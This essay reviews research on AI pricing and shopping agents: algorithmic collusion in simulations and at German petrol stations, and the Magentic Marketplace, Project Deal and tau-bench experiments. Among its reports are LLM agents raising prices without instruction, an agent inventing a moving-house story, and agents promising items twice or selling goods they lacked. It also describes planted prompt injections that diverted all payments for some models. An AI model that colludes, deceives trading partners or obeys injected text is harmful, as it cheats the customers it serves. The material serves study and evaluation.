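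The method's assumptions are less likely to hold for AI agents than for people. A participant has little reason to doubt an experimenter who says what result they expect. But an agent trained on text about Vending-Bench may doubt a prompt that insists the customers are real, and the prompt may even make it more suspicious. The two hints would then no longer bracket the agent's behavior in deployment. Checking the agent's reasoning for signs of disbelief would help, although an agent can suspect a test without writing that down.

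Cost is another obstacle. A solo year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $476 in fees with Opus 5.5, so 50 runs under each of the nine prompts would cost more than $200,000, and Arena games involve several agents. It would be cheaper to save a game at the moment a rival proposes a price floor and replay only the agent's reply under each prompt. This would provide hundreds of decisions for the price of a few full games but would miss what happens after the agents agree, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's price cut to $2.14.

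## Pricing algorithms in simulation and at petrol stations

The agents in Vending-Bench Arena fixed prices by email, so their cartels were easy to recognize. Pricing software can also reach high prices without sending messages. Economists showed this in simulations with simple learning programs, and later had a rare chance to look for the same effect in a real market, at German petrol stations. Prices rose in both settings, but researchers still disagree about why.

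### Two programs that learn to set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products, which cost 1 per unit to produce. The competitive price is about 1.47, which both firms would charge if each chose its most profitable price for a single round, given the other's price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. In every round, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The programs cannot communicate and start with no knowledge of the market.

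Both programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with one row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the last round, and one column for every price it could charge now. That makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. The cell Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price a after the pair of prices s. After each round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

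new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the firm has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the last term is the highest estimate in the new row. The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate, and δ is the weight on future profit. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. With these values, if a cell holds 5.00, the firm earns 0.30, and the highest estimate in the new row is 5.20, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

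At first the programs choose prices at random. Over time they explore less and more often choose the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index of profit:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 under competition, where a firm in this market earns about 0.22 per round, and 1 under monopoly, where it earns about 0.34. In 1,000 runs of the main experiment, the index averaged 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

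### The response to a price cut

Economists call high prices collusive only when firms reward one another for keeping them high and punish anyone who undercuts. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled on their prices, then forced one to charge less for a single round.

When one of two programs charging 1.78 was forced to cut its price, the other dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the undercutting firm's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their old level.

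Two control experiments support this reading. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, priced almost competitively. Programs that gave much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35) reached an index of only 0.16, and the coarse list of prices could account for up to 0.12 of that.

### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. A firm that changed its price every five minutes would take eight years to reach that number. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it.

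They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. So training in a sandbox gave the programs a head start, but little of the collusion carried over immediately.

This complicates the same paper's proposal that competition authorities could obtain a suspect program and test it in a replica of its market. A collusive program might look nearly competitive at first against an unfamiliar rival, so the authority would probably need the rivals' programs as well.

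den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, explain why the learning is so slow. They reduced the market to two prices, which gives these profits per round:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

The most durable collusive strategy in this market is "win-stay, lose-shift". A program following it charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. If one firm undercuts the other, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one.

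Punishing a rival is pointless while it still chooses many of its prices at random. In den Boer and colleagues' simulation, win-stay, lose-shift could not be an equilibrium until round 12,308, when random pricing had become rare enough. To reach it after that, both programs had to try the high price at about the same time, often by chance. Of 1,000 runs, 41% reached this strategy. About 53% ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria, though their prices could still be high. When random pricing faded 100 times faster, the share of runs ending in any collusive equilibrium fell from 46% to 1%.

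den Boer and colleagues also dispute the evidence of punishment, because strategies that are not collusive can produce the same dip and recovery in prices. The figure of 53% may not apply to a market with 15 prices, which offers far more possible strategies. But the objection to the price pattern does apply there, and it means that the forced price cut is weaker evidence of collusion than it first appears.

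### Rivals that learn in step

The journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in 2026, adds that the simulated firms all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time. They keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. The paper concludes that this much synchronization "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

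This objection is about firms learning at the same time, not setting prices at the same time. Other researchers have reported similarly high prices in markets where firms take turns setting them. Calvano and colleagues showed that the firms need not be identical. When one firm's cost was a quarter of the other's, the index was still 0.71. When a competitor entered and left at random, the index fell below 0.6, and punishments were often too mild to deter undercutting. But they left open what happens when firms use different kinds of algorithm. The assumption of identical software is most realistic where competitors buy it from the same supplier.

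### Learning only from the price charged

A program using the update rule above learns only about the price it has just charged. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) shows that this can keep prices high by mistake. In the paper's market, two firms sell identical goods with a unit cost of 2, the firm with the lower price makes the only sale, and nobody pays more than 10.

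Suppose both firms charge 8. They share the sale, and each earns (8 − 2)/2 = 3. A firm that charged 7.90 would win the whole sale and earn 5.90. But its program may have tried 7.90 earlier, when the rival was charging less, and recorded a poor result. If its estimate for 7.90 is below 3, the program keeps charging 8 and never corrects the estimate. A program that can calculate what it would have earned at other prices corrects the error at once.

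Asker and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning, with these median prices:

| What the program learns from | No weight on future profit | Future weight of 0.95, with memory of last prices |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.39 | 10.00 |
| Every price it could have charged | 2.13 | 6.25 |
| Highest competitive price, for comparison | 2.13 | 2.52 |

The competitive price is higher in the last column because that experiment used a coarser list of prices. In the middle column, the programs give no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment cannot be keeping the price at 8.39. Most of this error disappeared when the programs were programmed with only the fact that customers do not buy more at a higher price, and all 100 runs then settled at or below 3.84.

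A well-designed program may price far more competitively than a simple one, and Asker and colleagues find that much of the price increase is unrelated to punishment, even when programs value the future. But in that case, programs with the better learning rule still reached a price of 6.25, well above the competitive level.

Calvano and colleagues' short-sighted programs priced almost competitively, while those of Asker and colleagues set prices close to the monopoly level. How often the programs tried random prices probably explains part of the difference. When Asker and colleagues made their simple programs do this more often, the median price fell from about 8 to about 4.

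*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also finds near-monopoly prices without any built-in threat, and suggests widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such cases. Customers pay the same high price whether it results from a program's mistake or from programs punishing rivals, but the remedy differs, because better learning should correct a mistake but might make a program better at punishing rivals.

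### German petrol stations

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. According to Harrington (2024), stations widely adopted a product from a2i Systems. No public record lists which stations use such software, but German law makes their prices public. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices to infer which stations had adopted the software.

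Two of the researchers describe the method in an article with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They tracked four features of each station's pricing that software should change:

- how many times a day the price changed
- how quickly the station responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

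For each feature, the researchers found the week with the strongest evidence of a lasting change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, since a station might buy software because its profits were already changing. The researchers therefore relied on whether a brand's headquarters supported the software, which makes a station more likely to adopt it regardless of conditions in its own neighborhood. They could not observe this support directly, so they estimated it from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. The method assumes that brands did not also raise margins in other ways at the same time.

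The effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, depended on the competition:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% higher |

The directions in this table come from the published article's abstract. The figure of almost 40% comes from Clark and Ershov, who described the article shortly before it was published and also put the average effect of adoption at about 15%. People still quote lower figures from an earlier working paper, in which Assad reported 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs of stations that had both adopted.

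If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. They did not, so the software probably weakened competition. In markets where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but not more likely to follow price increases.

### What the petrol data cannot show

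The immediate price cuts resemble the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, but the researchers who studied the petrol stations never saw the software's code. They do not know whether it used Q-learning or whether neighboring stations had bought the same product. If the stations had, the supplier's software might have coordinated prices using data from both, without either program needing to learn anything about its rival. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the software companies or the petrol brands.

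Speed alone might also explain the higher margins. A station gains little from a price cut if its competitor matches it within minutes. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay show that fast automated pricing can support high prices without the usual collusive strategies. But in their model, prices can also rise when only one firm has the faster technology, whereas Assad and colleagues found no increase where only some stations had adopted algorithmic pricing.

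The petrol study therefore supports the simulations' claims that margins can rise when competitors delegate pricing to software and that the effect depends on how many do so. The study does not confirm the mechanism. The size of the increase in the simulations depends on the demand the designers chose, so a similar percentage at petrol stations would be a coincidence.

In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher prices. Another lawsuit made a similar claim against hotel operators in Las Vegas. These cases concern competitors that use the same company's software, so a verdict either way would be little evidence of whether separate programs can learn to collude.

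### Language models that set prices

Language models need no long training in a particular market, so the objection about hundreds of thousands of rounds does not apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had models set prices in a simulated market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

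Small changes in the prompt affected prices considerably. One version included an instruction to avoid actions that would undermine profitability, and another included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but higher with the first. A business owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about competitors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prices can rise above the competitive level in this way, but the size of the increase applies only to the prompts tested.

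Lin and colleagues, in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied firms that could sell several products. Their models tended to specialize, each dominating a different product. Firms sometimes divide a market this way to avoid competing. But competing firms also specialize when each can make a different product more cheaply, so specialization alone does not establish whether the models were colluding.

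Agrawal and colleagues placed language models in a double auction and varied whether the sellers could message one another. Sellers coordinated more when they could communicate. The amount of coordination also differed between models and changed when the prompt added oversight or urgent pressure from a superior.

### The missing competitive baseline

Most of these studies judge prices against the competitive price predicted by economic theory. Struski and colleagues point out that this comparison assumes models would reach the competitive price if they were not colluding. In their double auctions, where the competitive price was $2.00, last-round prices averaged $2.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.82 for GPT-5.4.

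If a researcher let Gemini sellers exchange messages in the same market and the price rose to $2.30, it would be 30 cents above the theoretical price but only 6 cents above what Gemini traders reached without messages. Comparing it with the theoretical price would therefore overstate the effect of the messages. With GPT-5.4, the same comparison would miss an increase, because a price of $2.00 would look perfectly competitive despite being 18 cents higher than usual for that model.

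Struski and colleagues' figures do not prove the earlier studies wrong, because those studies used other models and, in some cases, other kinds of market. Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of sellers with and without messages is less affected by the problem, because it does not depend on the theoretical price. The problem is most serious for silent agents whose only suspicious act is charging a high price.

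A control condition could separate collusion from poor pricing by removing only the opportunity to cooperate. In the main condition, two agents would compete with each other for the whole game. The control would keep the model, prompt, costs and demand the same, but the agent would face a different competitor in every round and be told so. It would still see a price history of the same length, but it could not reward or punish a competitor it would never meet again.

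Suppose the competitive price is 1.47, and agents charge 1.70 in the main condition and 1.60 in the control. Then 0.13 of the 0.23 excess does not depend on a continuing relationship, and only the remaining 0.10 could be due to collusion.

The researchers could then force a price cut in both conditions, as Calvano and colleagues did. An agent that copies the last price it saw would respond the same way to a familiar competitor and a new one. An agent that punishes undercutting should respond more strongly to a competitor it will meet again, and then return to the high price.

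It would also help to test each agent against a scripted competitor that always charges 1.47. The most profitable reply is also 1.47, so an agent that charges 1.60 is making a mistake. For programs that learn, Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes retraining one program while the others stay fixed. The retrained program finds a way to exploit its competitors only if they had been colluding.

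A regulator deciding whether to allow AI pricing may need a different baseline, because it needs to know whether AI would raise current prices. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* compares pricing algorithms with people, who also sometimes keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A model that charged everyone 1.60 by default would pass a test for collusion, but its customers would still be worse off if human managers had been charging 1.50.

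## Agents that trade for customers, with invented goods and with real ones

Pricing software works for sellers, but customers can also use AI agents to search for products, bargain and pay. Two experiments from late 2025 tested such agents. Microsoft simulated a market and invented every customer, business and preference, so it could calculate how well each agent had served its customer. Anthropic had agents trade its employees' own belongings. The employees then handed the goods over, and Anthropic could ask them what they thought.

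### Microsoft's invented customers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which each assistant agent shops for one customer and each service agent sells for one business. Assistants can search a directory of businesses, exchange messages with them and pay. Service agents can answer messages and send order proposals, which list items and prices. The directory gives only each business's name and a short description, so an assistant has to ask about anything else.

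The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or parking. A language model turned these preferences into an ordinary written request. The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, V is what the complete order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything they wanted and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items.

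Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. V is then $22. If the assistant pays $12 at a restaurant with both extras, the customer gains $10. If it pays $9 at a restaurant without live music, the customer loses $9.

This is Smith's induced value method, except that an instruction replaces the cash. Because the researchers know every value and price, they can add up the customers' gains, which they call consumer welfare, and compare the total with the maximum possible.

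They also compared the agents with three simple programs. The first chose at random among restaurants that served the right dishes, the second chose the cheapest of these, and the third chose at random among restaurants with both the dishes and the extras. With an ordinary keyword search, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat the first two programs. When the search gave each assistant its three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum and also beat the third program.

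Some of the agents' lead over the first two programs comes from the formula, which makes the whole meal worthless if one extra is missing. Neither program could take extras into account. A real customer would probably still enjoy a dinner without live music, so an agent that asks questions would have less of an advantage.

### More choice, worse purchases

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary on the company's website, gives approximate welfare in the restaurant market for searches that returned 3 and 100 businesses. The maximum was about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

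| Model | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 |

Every model did worse with more results. Bansal and colleagues report a 44% loss for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, which would make its final figure about $1,100.

GPT-5's score with three results means that the first three usually included a suitable restaurant. An assistant that ignored the other 97 would have lost little, so the longer list must have made the models choose worse. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred businesses and still did worse than when it saw only three. A company could avoid much of this loss by showing its agent a shorter list, though newer models may not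 need one.

### Taking the first offer

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the losses grew partly because assistants accept early offers. An assistant that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

They tested this tendency separately, with three businesses competing for each order. Qwen3-14B seldom managed to pay anyone, but every other model accepted the first proposal at least 60% of the time. In Microsoft's results, GPT-4o always took the first proposal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 choices. That is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce so strong a preference.

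It is less clear how much customers lose from this preference. In a companion test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical except for their position in the list. If the researchers used identical businesses for the proposals too, an assistant would have gained nothing by waiting. The welfare results also suggest that some models compared offers. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a random choice among suitable businesses. An agent that always took the first offer would not do better than random unless cheaper businesses tended to answer first. A clearer test would make the first offer worse by a known amount, such as $2, and count how often the assistant still accepted it.

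This tendency also makes other tests harder to interpret. If a model always picks the first option, researchers cannot tell from its choices whether it prefers low prices or high quality. *PriceBench* (2026), which studies booking agents, therefore checks each model for order effects and draws conclusions about preferences only for models that pass. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong bias toward early options in AI shoppers.

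### Fake awards and planted instructions

The researchers also let a business put manipulative text in its description. Some versions claimed false awards, invented thousands of satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, planting text that an AI agent may mistake for instructions from its operator. The strong prompt injection announced an emergency and told agents not to contact the competitors.

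| Model | False awards and reviews | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear effect | Diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Clear effect | Diverted all payments |

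A later experiment, in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), gives reason to doubt Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that the leading models of 2025 resisted ordinary persuasion well. Models chose between a well-known brand and an invented one with the same specifications. Claims such as clinical trials or customer testimonials led them to pick the invented brand 50% to 73% of the time. With moderately strong claims, Gemini picked it in 99.3% of cases.

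Both results may be right. The products in *Incumbent Advantage* were otherwise identical, so the models had little other information to use, while Microsoft's assistants could ask about prices and extras. Models may resist a sales pitch mainly when they have better information. In that case, an agent that asks for a menu before buying food would be safer than one choosing between two similar face creams.

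Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of Magentic Marketplace with the models of late 2026, so its scores describe models that are about a year old. The closest later work is *BazaarBench*, in which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market where 100 agents both buy and sell. They ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, then made multiple copies of each and had a different model take over 20 of the agents in each copy for another week.

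All five models tested, including GPT-5.5, tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of the tested sellers' deals that closed with the item missing or in worse condition than described rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling things the agents never had. A customer's own agent can therefore be the attacker, a case that Microsoft's tests did not cover.

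The double promises happen partly because the simulated platform does not reserve an item once a seller accepts an offer. People who arrange sales by private message have the same problem, but a platform that reserved items automatically could prevent it, whichever model the agents use.

### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for a week in December 2025, in the same San Francisco office as its Project Vend shop. The 69 participating employees each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became the instructions for an agent, which then traded on Slack without consulting its owner again.

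Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was binding, and Anthropic told participants which one only after they had completed a survey about all four.

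The binding market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which one agent bought as a gift for itself with its owner's permission. Two other agents arranged for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. While arranging this, one of them made up a story about moving house, but the people and the dog did meet.

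### What a stronger model was worth

The two mixed markets allowed Anthropic to estimate the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku:

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received by a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid by a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

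The median price was $12, so these differences are large. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average participant bought 2.7 items and sold 2.7. At that rate, a person with the weaker agent would lose about $14 through worse prices. The price estimates are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because they use only completed sales. Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities, which would make its bargaining advantage look larger than it was.

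The seller's gain and the buyer's saving are nearly equal, so prices should hardly change if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus. What one person gains from a stronger bargainer comes mostly from the other party. Extra deals could make the whole group better off, but there is no sign that Opus produced more of them overall. The binding market, where everyone had Opus, had 186 deals, and the other three markets averaged about 199.

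Aggressive instructions made no detectable difference to prices. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.275). Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid $0.56 more than others, which was also not significant (p = 0.778). This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways, such as having goods that were harder to sell. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that prompting strategies do affect how well agents perform.

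### Did people notice?

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals made by Haiku and Opus as about equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

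With a sample this small, at least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Participants also saw the results of all four markets side by side, which a real customer could not do. Someone who sold a bike for $38 could not know that a better agent could have sold it for $65.

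A less worrying explanation is that people may have cared more about which items they got than about price differences of a few dollars per item. If Haiku found someone a book they really wanted, they could reasonably prefer its results despite having paid too much. Anthropic can't rule this out because it does not know what each item was worth to each person.

### The second snowboard

When participants in Project Deal met to exchange their goods, one man found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Microsoft's experiment could not have revealed such a mistake, because its formula counts a purchase as a success if a simulated customer asks for a snowboard and gets one at a fair price. The designers could add "already owns a snowboard" to a customer's profile, but only if they thought of it beforehand. In Project Deal, the information was missing because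 the interview was short and nobody had foreseen the problem.

But Anthropic can't say how much the mistake cost. Perhaps the man wanted a spare, or could resell the board for what he paid. It also can't say how close the market as a whole came to the best possible result. About two thirds of the listed items did not sell, which could mean that the agents missed good deals or that nobody wanted the items. Microsoft can answer such questions exactly for its own customers.

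The two experiments also differ in other ways that affect what they can show:

| | Magentic Marketplace | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Invented and fully known | Real and partly known |
| Trading partners | Businesses with no previous relationship | Colleagues in one office |
| Attackers | Several kinds | None |
| Repetition | Five runs per experiment, with public code | One week, four parallel markets |

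The colleagues had reasons to treat one another well. One participant told his agent that he wanted to be seen as nice, not as a haggler. List's card dealers were also more honest with local buyers who might return. Project Deal's smooth trading is therefore weak evidence about sales between strangers and no evidence about attacks, because nobody tried one. Microsoft's experiment is better evidence about whether a dishonest business could divert an agent's payments.

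Anyone can run Magentic Marketplace again with a new model. Anthropic could partly repeat its experiment by giving the 69 sets of instructions to newer models and comparing the prices, but it would still have to ask the participants whether they liked the results. No simulation could have produced its finding that 46% of participants would pay for such a service.

Project Deal is less of a field experiment than its use of real goods suggests. The comparison between Opus and Haiku comes entirely from the two mixed markets, where participants did not exchange any goods. People answered the interview expecting to trade, so their preferences were real, but the deals behind the price effects were simulated.

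### Shopping agents in use

A test by the payments company Visa (2026) comes closer to the snowboard problem. It gave 22 models 15 shopping challenges, such as buying a television for someone who has not stated all their needs. The model has to discover those needs in conversation and should buy nothing if no product fits. The models passed 57.2% of attempts, with individual scores from 28.9% to 82.2%. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that many failed because they did not ask the right question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. So agents in late 2026 can still miss needs that a customer did not think to mention, at least in a test designed to check for this.

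Most figures from real shops measure how much people use agents. Visa (2025) predicted that 2025 would be the last year consumers shopped and checked out alone. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. Stripe's head of economic research says that the technology is only three months old and that customers who try it seem to come back.

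Other figures sound much larger because they measure something else. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks Black Friday and Cyber Monday orders at shops in the company's network, reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season. Agent orders could still be a tiny share of the total if there were almost none before. State of AI cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI influenced about 20% of online holiday sales in 2025, but this includes purchases people completed themselves. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, while only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

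Forter also found that the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Agents may overspend, or people may use them to buy more expensive things. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations because shoppers weren't randomly assigned to agents.

No researcher, platform or regulator appears to have published data on how well deployed agents serve their customers. The available figures do not show whether agents overpay, accept the first offer, fall for false claims or do worse when they run on cheaper models. The agents they cover mostly fill a cart and pay the shop's listed price, so the bargaining advantage in Project Deal may not apply to them. Shops could begin by publishing return rates for agents' orders alongside those for similar orders that people placed themselves.

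## Simulated shoppers compared with real people

Two teams have checked programmed buyers against human ones, as Vernon Smith urged. They used τ-bench, a widely used test in which an AI agent handles customer service and a second language model plays the customer. The teams had hundreds of people play the customer instead, and kept the same agent and scoring. Most simulated customers made the agent look better than it was with people, and they were also poor indicators of which tasks were hard.

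### How a retail task works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent receives the store's policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's database. For example, the policy allows the agent to return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

The simulated customer follows an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one of the 115 retail tasks, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and to know both amounts. The agent has to learn this by talking to her, find that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and process the return.

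When the customer ends the conversation, software compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, however it worded its replies.

This rule is objective and easy to apply, but it can reward bad service. An agent that processed the return without asking Mei to confirm would break the store's policy and still score 1. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Doing nothing can pass when the right response is to refuse a request, because a refusal leaves the database unchanged.

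### Participants in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and each customer went through all the retail tasks three times:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
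| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The same agent therefore scored up to 9 percentage points higher when the customer changed. Three runs are too few to measure the gap precisely, but someone comparing two published scores could easily mistake an easier customer for a better agent.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in nearly every group they compared. Each person played the customer in four of 18 tasks. The researchers had sorted the 18 tasks into six difficulty levels by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

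The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50% with the simulated customer. These averages are close because larger errors on different tasks partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded in simulation but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

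The error on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it looks, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row. The task then counts as impossible, and almost any new set of customers will make it look easier. Chance cannot explain the error on the 60% tasks in the same way, because on a rerun their success rate should rise toward the average for all retail tasks, about 68%, rather than fall to 39%. However, only three tasks were at the 60% level.

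The simulation was also more accurate for some people than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. So a simulated rate of 50% was about right for the first group and 11 points too high for the second. Among young participants, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

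### An index of resemblance

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. GPT-5.2 was the agent, and 31 language models also played the customer.

Their taxonomy separates how customers behave from how they judge the agent. It divides behavior into communication style, the amount and timing of information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each measured habit, a simulated customer scores

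100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates),

where the two rates are the simulated customer's and the people's. People used polite expressions in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores 200 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. A perfect match scores 100.

The User-Sim Index averages six scores: the four behavior scores, one for matching people's success rates, and one for matching their ratings of the agent. The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

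The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. With four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, it succeeded less often than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following the task instructions, since the models did not closely resemble people either.

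A high index score is weak evidence that a simulated customer is good enough for testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as telling them to approve broken work or giving them the wrong goal. The behavioral part of the index did not reliably detect any of these faults. Average counts of polite phrases and average message lengths can stay much the same when a customer accepts something they should have rejected.

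### The same exchange with two customers

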